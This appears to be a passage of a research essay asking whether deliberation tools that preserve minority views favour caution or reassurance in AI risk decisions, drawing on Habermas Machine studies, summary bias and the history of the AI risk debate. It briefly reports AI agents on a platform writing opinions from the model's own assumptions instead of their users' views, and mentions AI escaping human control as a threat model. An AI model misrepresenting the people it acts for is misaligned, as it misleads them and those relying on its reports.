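# Do Tools That Preserve Dissent Favour Caution, or Protect Both Sides of AI Risk Debates?

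## What dissent-preserving tools do, and what neutrality would mean

A dissent-preserving tool is a procedure or software that records, displays or gives weight to minority views instead of reporting only the consensus. Some of these tools are centuries old. The Roman Catholic Church, for example, would not declare anyone a saint until a "devil's advocate" had argued against it. Newer tools use language models. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describes software that can turn thousands of public comments into a structured map of themes while keeping minority positions that would otherwise be lost.

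People often recommend tools that preserve dissent for decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), because the first warning of a catastrophe may come from a few people whom most of their colleagues think mistaken. The same tools also protect the few who think the danger is exaggerated. It is therefore an open question whether these tools favour caution, which here means accepting delay, restriction or extra checking to reduce the chance of severe harm.

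Software for group deliberation does not always preserve dissent. Participants in Polis, an open-source platform, submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software then groups people who share opinions and, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, highlights points of consensus or division. Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* instead emphasises that Polis features statements that win support across groups, which makes divisive views less prominent. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, gives dissent even less prominence by drafting a single statement for a divided group to endorse.

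### One panel, two votes

Suppose a company's ten-person panel splits 8 to 2 over whether to release a new AI model. In the warning version, eight vote to release it and two object that it is dangerous, pointing out that the testers tried it only with its internet access switched off. In the reassurance version, eight vote to hold it back and two object that the danger is overstated. The two dissenters argue that the alarming test result came from a set-up in which the testers did half the work for the model, and that a hospital network is waiting for the product.

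Now suppose the chair reports only the consensus. The chief executive receives a one-line recommendation, to release in the warning version and to delay in the reassurance version, and she cannot tell that the vote was 8 to 2 rather than 10 to 0. In the warning version, she never learns that another week of testing with the internet access switched on might answer the objection. In the reassurance version, she never learns that the alarming result may be an artefact, or that the delay would harm patients.

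A written dissent also lets people check afterwards who was right. This probably makes it more useful to people who warn of a risk than to people who call the risk overstated, even when the rule for keeping dissents is identical. If the company releases the model and something goes wrong, the two who warned can point to the file. If the company holds the model back, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have caused harm, so the two who called the majority's fear overstated have to wait for indirect evidence, such as a rival's release of a similar model without harm.

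The two objectors in the warning version form a warning minority, which thinks a danger is greater, or the precautions weaker, than the majority believes. Those in the reassurance version form a reassuring minority, which thinks a danger is smaller, or the precautions more burdensome, than the majority believes. Both labels depend on the reference group, the population within which a view is counted as majority or minority. Two people who object to a release may be outvoted on the panel but agree with most of the public, while two who call a danger overstated may be alone on a safety board but have the support of the whole sales department. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who trust the opinion of "the world" usually mean the part of it they meet, their own party, church or class. Which views on AI risk are in the minority has varied with the year and with the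 group doing the counting.

### Neutral in rule, neutral in effect

The swap test checks whether a tool takes sides. The majority and minority exchange positions while everything else stays fixed, including the numbers, the seniority of the dissenters and the quality of their evidence. A neutral tool should treat the minority the same in both cases. *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes similar "flip tests" for AI models. These swap the organisation, ideology or client attached to a position in otherwise identical scenarios. Evaluators then measure whether the model's answers lean towards the company that built it.

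A tool that passes the swap test is neutral in rule. A rule that lets any two panel members attach a written dissent passes. If it instead let them attach a statement of safety concerns, it would fail, because the two objectors in the reassurance version have no safety concern to state.

A tool is neutral in effect if using it moves decisions towards caution as often as away from it. A tool can pass the swap test perfectly and still be far from neutral in effect, because its effect depends on what the institution was doing before.

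In a hypothetical institution that makes 40 contested decisions a year, the minority warns in 20 and reassures in the other 20. Managers have been leaving 15 of the warnings out of their reports, but only 5 of the reassurances. Under a new rule, the decision-maker sees every dissent, and one in five of the newly heard dissents changes the decision. Three decisions therefore move towards caution and one moves away from it. If managers had instead been leaving out 5 warnings and 15 reassurances, the same rule would have moved one decision towards caution and three away from it.

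More generally, let *W* be the number of warnings that went unheard before the tool arrived, and *R* the number of reassurances. Let *p* be the share of those warnings that change a decision once heard, and *q* the share of those reassurances that do. The net number of decisions that move towards caution is then *pW* − *qR*. In the first example, this is 0.2 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.

This can happen even if the managers are unbiased. Suppose they leave out half of all dissents regardless of content, but most panels at this institution favour release, so 30 of the 40 minorities are warning minorities and 10 are reassuring. The unheard dissents again come to 15 and 5, and the rule again moves a net two decisions towards caution. An even-handed rule does more for whichever side is outvoted more often. The shares *p* and *q* may also differ. A vivid warning might sway an executive more than a dry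 assurance would, or less if acting on the warning costs money.

A tool need not be neutral in effect. If an institution has been suppressing warnings, a tool that corrects this will move decisions towards caution, and it should. The reverse holds for an institution that has been suppressing reassurance. A tool that fails the swap test is not necessarily bad either, since people may have good reasons to guard against one kind of error more than the other. But they should then defend that preference openly, and not describe the tool as protecting dissent in general.

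### Mill's argument

The best-known defence of dissent, Mill's, applies whichever side the dissenter takes. He held that all of mankind would have no more right to silence one person than that person would have to silence mankind. If the lone opinion is true, those who silence it lose the chance to correct an error, and they can rule this out only by assuming that they are infallible. If it is false, the majority lose the livelier grasp of their own view that comes from having to defend it. Most often, Mill thought, each side holds part of the truth and the dissenter supplies what the accepted view leaves out. The panel could easily be in this position. If the model is dangerous with internet access and harmless without it, either pair of dissenters might hold the part of the truth that the majority lacks.

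On the large practical questions of politics, he thought a party of order and a party of progress were both necessary, each keeping the other within reason. He went further than equal treatment by arguing that if either opinion deserved active encouragement, it was the one that "happens at the particular time and place to be in a minority". This favours minorities over majorities, but it passes the swap test because the encouragement would go to the other side if the positions on the panel were exchanged.

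Mill also denied that hearing dissent should make anyone hesitate. He considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgement. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. Mill agreed that they must act, but replied that an opinion must be open to contradiction to justify acting on it. A person who has sought out objections and still not changed his mind has better grounds for confidence than one who avoided them. By this reasoning, if eight panel members hear the other two out and remain unpersuaded, they have better grounds than before for their decision, whether it is to release the model or hold it back.

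Mill also argued that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, and needs open discussion as much as its truth does. This applies to both sides of disputes about catastrophe, since people who fear disaster might say that reassurance is too dangerous to circulate, whatever its merits, and people who fear stagnation might say the same of alarm.

Mill's reasons are all arguments against silencing people. They justify giving the two dissenters a hearing, but they do not settle whether the dissenters should also have extra votes, extra time or a veto.

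### The case for better collective reasoning

Advocates of AI tools for "epistemics", or how people work out what is true and whom to trust, start from the dangers of AI. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) opens by claiming that humanity does not know what it is doing with AI progress. It proposes tools for tracing where claims come from, forecasting, planning for different scenarios and helping groups decide. One, "fast facilitation", would let a group quickly identify its main points of agreement and disagreement and reach a decision that everyone can live with.

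In a second 2026 essay, on how AI could change the way people form beliefs, Forethought writes that better epistemics could "radically improve our prospects of safely navigating the transition to advanced AI". Decision-makers could keep pace with events, would make fewer catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance, and would be harder to manipulate. But the essay also describes how AI could make the world harder to understand, by accident or through malice, and concludes that either outcome is possible.

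Neither essay discusses whether the tools would help warnings or reassurances more. Both claim that people with more accurate beliefs will handle AI more safely. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from 2026, does not address the question either, though its main example of error runs in both directions. It warns that tools that mislead people undetected could lead them to hand the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or to deny proper moral concern to digital minds that deserve it. It also warns that someone with an agenda could build a tool that passes for a neutral aid, but does not specify what the agenda might be.

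Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written as a personal view, argues that many powerful people underestimate the risk of an AI takeover. The writer's own probability of a takeover would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. This is a reason to expect tools with neutral rules to favour caution, because accurate tools would correct the underestimate. Similarly, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says that coordination tools could help developers go slowly enough to be justifiably confident of safety.

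The 2024 argument depends on its premise about who is currently mistaken. A member of the reassuring minority, convinced that the powerful overestimate the risk, would expect the same tools to reduce caution and could support them just as sincerely. The 2024 piece comes close to this point when it says that people may invest more readily in a new method while they still expect it to support their existing beliefs.

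A tool can also improve reasoning without preserving dissent. One tool sketched in *Collective Epistemics* would extend "community notes", which users of the social network X attach to misleading posts, to the whole internet. Readers would see a note only if a large consensus of them would find it helpful. If the panel's dissents had to pass such a filter, the two members would need to win over a good part of the eight before anyone outside could read their objection. The filter's rule is neutral, and it would block either a warning or a reassurance that lacked this support.

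Accurate beliefs might not end the split. Ten panel members could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much delay a given risk justifies. Wichers draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values conflict permanently to argue that democracies should preserve the losing side's view so that voters can revise the decision later. Forethought concedes that very deep disagreements over values might remain even in its more sensible world.

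### Where a tilt can enter

A tool can favour one side in four respects: who may dissent and about what, how people weigh the dissent, which side must prove its case, and what a dissenter can do. A tool that is fair in one respect may still be unfair in another.

Rules about who may dissent, and about what, can favour one side before any argument begins. The devil's advocate's role was only to argue against canonisation. If a company copied that role by appointing someone to argue against every release but nobody to argue against every delay, its process would favour delay from the start.

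Somebody then has to weigh the dissents that get in. A chair who counts everyone equally gives the two objectors a fifth of the vote in both versions. If she weights each objection by the size of the harm it describes, the warning will usually count for more, because a catastrophe does more harm than a late product. The reliability trackers that Forethought proposes would make it easier to weight people by their record of past predictions. This could work against minorities who warn of rare disasters, even though it looks fairer, because they will have few chances to be proved right.

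The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a decision and which side must supply it. If the company has to show that the model is safe, the two members who warn need only raise a serious doubt, while the two who reassure must persuade eight colleagues that the doubt is unfounded. If the company releases every model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, the two who warn have the harder task.

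Finally, tools differ in whether they let a dissenter speak, delay or block. A right to speak passes the swap test easily. A right to delay fails it when the model is not yet released, even if any two members can use it to postpone the panel's decision by a month. The model stays unreleased for that month whether the two members oppose release or want it, because those who want it can only postpone a decision to hold the model back. A right to block has the same defect wherever release needs a positive decision, since two members who warn can stop a release, but two who reassure gain nothing by stopping a vote for delay. The lean comes from the starting point, not the wording of the rule. If the model is already on sale and the panel is voting on whether to withdraw it, the same right of delay keeps it on sale.

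## AI deliberation tools and the minorities they represent

The chair of the ten-person panel could give a language model all ten opinions and ask it to draft one statement that everybody can accept. The chief executive would then learn about the two objectors only from that statement. How much of their views it includes depends on how the software combines the opinions, and may also depend on whether the model leans towards warning or reassurance.

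Most of the direct evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting such statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, and published the results in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model used these opinions to write many candidate statements for the group (32 in an example from a later paper by the same team for the Knight First Amendment Institute). A second language model used each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each statement. The software turned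 these predictions into a ranking for each person and used the rankings to simulate an election among the statements.

Participants saw the leading candidate statements, ranked them and privately criticised the winner. The model then wrote new statements using the original opinions, the first winner and the criticisms, and the software ran another simulated election. The group ranked the revised statements, and each person chose between the best first draft and the best revision. In three cohorts, people preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time.

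The Schulze method, one way to count the simulated votes, compares candidate statements two at a time by counting how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins, and a further rule settles cases where the results run in a circle. In a group split 4 to 1, the four prevail whenever they agree, so if they all prefer a one-sided statement to a balanced one, the one-sided statement wins that comparison 4 to 1. The fifth person's ranking decides only when the four are evenly divided. A lone dissenter does well if the majority does not mind a statement that includes the objection.

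The count itself passes the swap test because it uses only the rankings, not their subject. If the software favours one side, the cause must be the language models that write the candidates and predict the rankings.

Designers could also choose a counting rule that favours dissenters. In a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, the rules ranged from adding up everyone's predicted approval to considering only the least satisfied person. If four people would score a one-sided statement at 0.9 and a fifth would score it at 0.1, while all five would score a balanced statement at 0.6, the totals are 3.7 and 3.0, so addition selects the one-sided statement. A rule that considers only the least satisfied person selects the balanced one, because its lowest score is 0.6 rather than 0.1. The result would be the same whether the lone dissenter was giving a warning or a reassurance. One drawback of using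 approval scores instead of rankings, according to the team's paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that participants can gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators. In 75 groups of six, they picked one member at random to write the group's statement and promised that person a bonus for each statement the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts, with no round of criticism. A group of 155 outside raters judged that the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view, so the two objectors on the panel might have done as well if a colleague had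 written the statement.

### How much of the minority's view survives

To measure the minority's influence, the team used software that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line through this space from "disagree" to "agree" and gave every opinion and every group statement a position on it. They then estimated the weight *w* that best fitted the equation

statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

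Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts of the group statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority stands at +1 and the minority at −1, this change moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the minority. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves back towards the minority. If a company used an AI deliberation tool but skipped the criticism to save time, the minority would probably lose the extra weight.

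The measure is fairly crude. Positions on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own stance, and they do not capture people's arguments. For example, "Release the model soon, with care" is closer to the two objectors' position than "release the model now", but it omits their point that the testers had switched off the model's internet access. The average also combines groups with one dissenter and groups with two, so it does not show how one person fared against four.

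The participants' own views also changed. People disagreed at the outset in 803 of the 1,047 rounds. By the end, the majority had grown in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would have produced the opposite pattern, since a majority has more members who could switch. In one cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

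Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that the mediation, and not just exposure to other people's views, caused the convergence. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human's statement won, so human mediators may have the same effect.

The machine therefore gave minorities more than their share of the text but left fewer people in the minority. The text may be all that matters if the panel meets once, but if it meets every month, an objector who now agrees with the majority will not raise the problem at the next meeting. Mill would have welcomed the change if good arguments had caused it, but the experiment cannot establish that they did. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the results fit two explanations equally well. Participants may have reasoned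 their way to common ground, or the model may have found wording that was acceptable enough to everyone. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overemphasises agreement and confines participants to private tasks.

On the panel, all ten members could endorse "release after appropriate testing" while disagreeing about whether the testing so far was appropriate. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem on a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It compares ten ways of producing a collective statement. The method whose statements best represented the agents scored only 1.5 or 2.2 out of 5, depending on the judge, for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Asking a model to be specific raised that score to 2.9 or 3.9, but the statements represented the agents less well. The evidence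 is limited because it covers only ten deliberations and the judges were language models. But it is consistent with the worry that a minority can gain a place in a consensus statement by giving up its specific objection.

### Maps and slates

Polis avoids this by not writing a consensus statement. Each participant's votes on the short statements form a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. The software places people with similar rows near each other on a map and divides them into groups. If the two objectors voted alike, and against the other eight, on several statements about testing, they could appear as a separate group. The chief executive could see how many they were and which statements they rejected. She would learn their reasons only if somebody had submitted them as statements to vote on. A single objector might not form a group, and would then appear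 as an outlying point in another group.

Reversing every vote does not change the distances between people, so the calculation passes the swap test. It also does not use the meaning of the statements, so a language model's opinions cannot affect it. Organisers could still bias the result through the statements they supply at the start.

Generative social choice, a method proposed by Sara Fish and colleagues, produces a "slate" of several statements. Low and colleagues say it guarantees that the slate will represent written opinions in proportion to their support. The method uses a language model to estimate how much a given person would agree with a statement and to write new statements that a given set of people would support. If a slate of *k* statements is to represent *n* people, each statement should represent *n*/*k* of them. The procedure looks for the statement that some group of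 *n*/*k* people would support most strongly, adds it to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

Under a proportional rule, if a panel of ten chooses a slate of five statements, each statement represents two people, so two objectors who agree with each other are guaranteed one. With a slate of three, each statement represents more than three people, so the two objectors are not guaranteed one. If 1,000 people comment and the slate has ten statements, a minority needs about 100 members to be guaranteed one. The threshold is the same for warnings and reassurances. But very small minorities have no guarantee of being represented, and the first warning may come from one of them.

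### What long summaries leave out

Minorities seem to fare worse when a model condenses hundreds of opinions and nobody can criticise the draft. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationNBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions. The researchers had 18 language models summarise these opinions. They also collected 4,500 people's judgements of summaries and trained a smaller model on them to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

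To study minorities, the researchers gathered another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. People counted as a minority if they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented these people less well than other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to pick out opinions whose text was unusual. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. For comparison, the average scores of the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart.

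The two definitions mostly identified different people, and neither identifies the losing side of a vote. One self-described minority member wrote only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, a view many others shared. One of the unusual texts was about using AI to brew kombucha. On tariffs, the software searched for unusual texts among supporters and opponents separately, so it found people with rare reasons rather than a rare stance.

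The study is therefore better evidence about rare reasons than about outvoted positions. It is still relevant to the panel, because either pair of objectors might have noticed something nobody else had. A summary could include the fact that two members favoured delay but omit the detail about internet access, or include the fact that two favoured release but omit the testers' help. The scoring model is also only a rough guide, since its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human judgements.

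These results do not contradict the Habermas Machine's. That system handled about five opinions at a time, its designers trained it to win each person's approval, and participants could object to the draft. The summarisers had to compress 1,000 opinions without any feedback from participants. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of AI-assisted deliberation, add that minority viewpoints are often scarce in models' training text. A model may therefore have seen few good statements of the view it has to summarise.

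### When support for a dissenter backfires

Software can also help a dissenter during the discussion. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and let the seniors decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group used an online chat to discuss whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Each time they could choose a safe and proven option, a bold and unproven one, or an unattractive compromise. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so each junior started out disagreeing with all three seniors.

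Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a language model posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages. The model rephrased these and posted them among its own counterarguments, so that the seniors could not tell where an objection came from. Lee and colleagues expected this to make the juniors feel safer.

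The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, went the other way:

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors who could send private messages typed more, about 709 characters against 578 without AI, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also felt they had less influence. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference.

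Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. Seniors gave little weight to objections that seemed to come from software; one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors knew that some of the ignored messages were theirs. When the model posted only its own arguments, seniors could ignore it without rejecting anybody. Juniors using the relay also had to wait for the model's turn to post, and some thought the model had changed their tone or were unsure who was responsible for the result.

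The same could happen to the two objectors on the panel. If software rewrites their dissent to protect them, the chief executive may not realise that two of her staff hold that view. Lee and colleagues think a relay might still be worthwhile where people are severely punished for dissenting openly. Their sample was small, with 12 juniors using each version of the tool.

In every group, the seniors were cautious and the junior was bold, so the junior was closer to a reassuring minority than a warning one, although neither task concerned a catastrophe. Lee and colleagues did not test bold seniors with a cautious junior. Seniors might find a relayed warning harder to dismiss, because they would share the blame if it proved right, or they might ignore it just as readily.

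### How a model's own leanings could break neutrality

A language model can acquire a leaning from its training text or from the later training that shapes its answers. If it leans towards caution, the candidate statements it writes might present warnings more persuasively than reassurances, and its predicted rankings might overestimate how many people would accept a cautious compromise.

An average over many groups could hide a drafting model's leaning towards caution. On a scale where +1 means holding the AI product back and −1 means releasing it, a model with no leaning that gives every minority a weight of 0.36 would place the statement at −0.28 when the minority warns and at +0.28 when it reassures. If the model also pushed every statement 0.1 towards caution, the positions would be −0.18 and +0.38. The weights estimated from these positions would be 0.41 for the warning minority and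 0.31 for the reassuring one, but the average would still be 0.36 if both situations were equally common.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is evidence that slanted statements did not drive the changes of opinion in the study, but it does not show whether the machine treats minorities who warn about AI risk the same as those who offer reassurance.

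Models have consistent leanings on AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in a survey, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%. A researcher who answers 0% or 50% falls within the human range but outside the range of nearly all the models. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect published polls and other human writing, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

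Kauk measured the models' own estimates, not their summaries of other people's estimates. If the same tendency affected summaries, it would pull both extremes towards 10%. Which minority's view would be distorted more depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Moving an estimate from 50% to 10% shifts it by 40 points and divides it by 5, while moving one from 0.1% to 10% shifts it by only about 10 points but multiplies it by 100.

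Other leanings could favour either side. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when people ask what to study or invest in, which could favour releasing an AI product. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine leading models on 48 Swiss referendums. Two of the models answered No to between 83% and 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which the researchers interpret as aversion to change. Such a model might favour holding back an unreleased product but keeping a released one on sale. The models' positions on an abstract political questionnaire did not predict their referendum votes, so asking a model for its opinion on AI risk may be a poor way to predict how it will treat the panel's dissenters.

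A model's willingness to act on a given risk may matter as much as its estimate of that risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on tasks in navigation, medical triage and finance. Within each task, most of the models' choices were consistently related to how risky they judged a situation to be. Their attitudes to risk also covered a narrower range than the people's. A model used as a drafter could therefore report the panel's probabilities correctly and still favour one view of how much delay they justify.

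Direct evidence that a model's leaning affects which opinions get into a summary is older and concerns party politics. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites a study in which small early models favoured left-of-centre positions when summarising opinions from social media. A more recent hint comes from Habermolt, on a topic closer to AI risk. In one deliberation there, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting their users began with "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of the agents had substantial notes on their users' views, but Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own assumptions came through instead. Opinions written after users were interviewed about the topic were more varied, though the sample included only 33 of these. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised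 one. The repeated opening does not show which side the opinions took, but agents could easily have misrepresented users with unusual views in either direction without those users noticing.

### A swap test for an AI safety question

None of these studies ran a swap test on a question about risk. Tessler and colleagues came closest in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, where one of the nine questions concerned climate change. Support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%. But the majority already favoured precaution, so the rise could reflect either a pull towards the majority or a pull towards caution.

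A direct test could use the panel's question in groups of five. Researchers would ask a large pool of people whether a company should release a new AI model now or hold it back for another month of testing, then form groups split 4 to 1. In half the groups, the lone member would want to hold the model back, and in the other half, the lone member would want to release it. The researchers would match the groups on education, strength of opinion and the length and quality of the written arguments. Every group would use the same drafting software, version and instructions.

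Because some models seem averse to change, the test should also include groups that discuss a product already on sale. This separates a leaning towards caution from a leaning towards leaving things as they are:

| Situation | Majority of four | Minority of one | Would a leaning towards caution help the minority? | Would a leaning towards the status quo help the minority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet released | Release | Hold back | Yes | Yes |
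| Not yet released | Hold back | Release | No | No |
| Already on sale | Keep on sale | Withdraw | Yes | No |
| Already on sale | Withdraw | Keep on sale | No | Yes |

Half of the groups in each row should see the question in reverse ("Should the company hold the model back?"), in case the software favours whichever side answers yes.

The main measure would be how much of the dissenter's view the final statement keeps. Before the discussion, the researchers would break each dissenter's opinion into separate claims, such as "the testers switched off internet access" or "a hospital network is waiting". Raters unaware of the test's purpose would then mark which claims appeared in the final statement. If statements kept an average of three claims in five from warning minorities and two in five from reassuring ones, the difference would be 0.2 in favour of warnings. The researchers could also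 calculate the minority weight *w* separately for each row of the table, ask the dissenters whether the statement represented them, and record whether they had changed their minds.

If the share of surviving claims varied between groups with a standard deviation of 0.25, each row would need about 98 groups for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. That is roughly 980 people for an unreleased product and about 1,960 for the whole table, slightly more than the 1,692 who took part in the Habermas Machine's three main cohorts.

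A difference would not prove that the model was biased, because majorities might find one kind of concession easier to make. Four people who want to release a product may lose little by adding "after further tests", while four who fear it may refuse to add that the danger could be overstated. To check this, the researchers could compare the software's predicted rankings with the rankings people gave. If the predictions were equally accurate in every row, the difference would more likely come from the participants or from how the model writes its candidate statements. The researchers could then have human mediators draft statements from the same opinions and see whether the difference remained.

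The result would hold only for the model tested. Kauk found that more expensive models gave higher estimates of AI risk, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. A company that upgraded its drafting software would need to run the test again.

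## The AI risk debate: which side has been the minority

In 2014, few AI researchers said publicly that their work might lead to human extinction, and the best-known warnings came from outside the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought the idea to a mass audience. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies wanted to slow development because of such dangers, and the president of the United States was calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. A tool that protects the minority on AI risk would have protected different people in 2014 than in 2026, and in 2026 whom it protected would also have depended on which institution used it.

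### From 2014 to 2022

Several prominent researchers dismissed the danger. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

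Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher could expect superintelligence in 40 years and still think it might be disastrous. The poll found that a small minority, 7.5%, expected superintelligence within 25 years, but it did not measure how many of the fellows were worried.

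In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that obscured the disagreement in another way. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid pitfalls, but did not mention extinction. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who thought fears of a machine takeover were misplaced. Like a statement from the Habermas Machine, the letter was worded mildly enough for people who disagreed to sign it, and anyone who counted the signatures would have seen a consensus.

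People who worried about catastrophe were also scarce inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was working at OpenAI in July 2017 when he said on a podcast that its technical safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Alexander (2026) recounts this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and adds that Amodei's faction usually lost its arguments with a more commercial one.

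In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, fearing that people would use it for spam and propaganda. The company then released it, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. According to The Indian Express, critics now cite the episode as proof that laboratories overestimate worst cases. People who call a danger overstated seldom get such evidence, but it is a weak guide to current models, which can run code and use other software, unlike GPT-2.

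### The 2023 statement and its critics

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers, changed sides in 2023. Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Bengio began warning about it too. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who remained unworried.

That May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Because the statement named extinction, signing it revealed more about a person's views than signing had in 2015. But it didn't commit signatories to any remedy, and all three executives went on building larger models.

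LeCun responded that AI researchers most often reacted to such prophecies with a face-palm. Ng expected AI to help with pandemics and climate change. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause these disasters, and that discussing them distracted people from the harm it was already doing.

Narayanan's objection is hard to place on a scale from alarm to reassurance, because someone who shares it might reassure people about extinction but warn them about discrimination or fraud. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from the radio network NPR (McQue, 2026), accordingly describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides. A tool has to specify which danger is under debate before it can identify the minority.

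For a while, governments' views were closer to the signatories'. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

### What researchers told AI Impacts

LeCun's remark was a claim about what most researchers thought, which a series of surveys can partly check. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has four times surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question on extinction, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 2016 survey instead asked how likely it was that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" effect in the long run, with human extinction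 as an example.

| Survey | Respondents analysed | Response rate | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 results. The median of 5% comes from the 1,321 researchers whose answers Kauk compared with those of language models. Their mean was 16.2%, because some gave very high answers. At least half of them saw a risk of 5% or more, five months after LeCun's remark. A researcher can put the risk at 5% and still dislike talk of doom, so this does not quite refute him.

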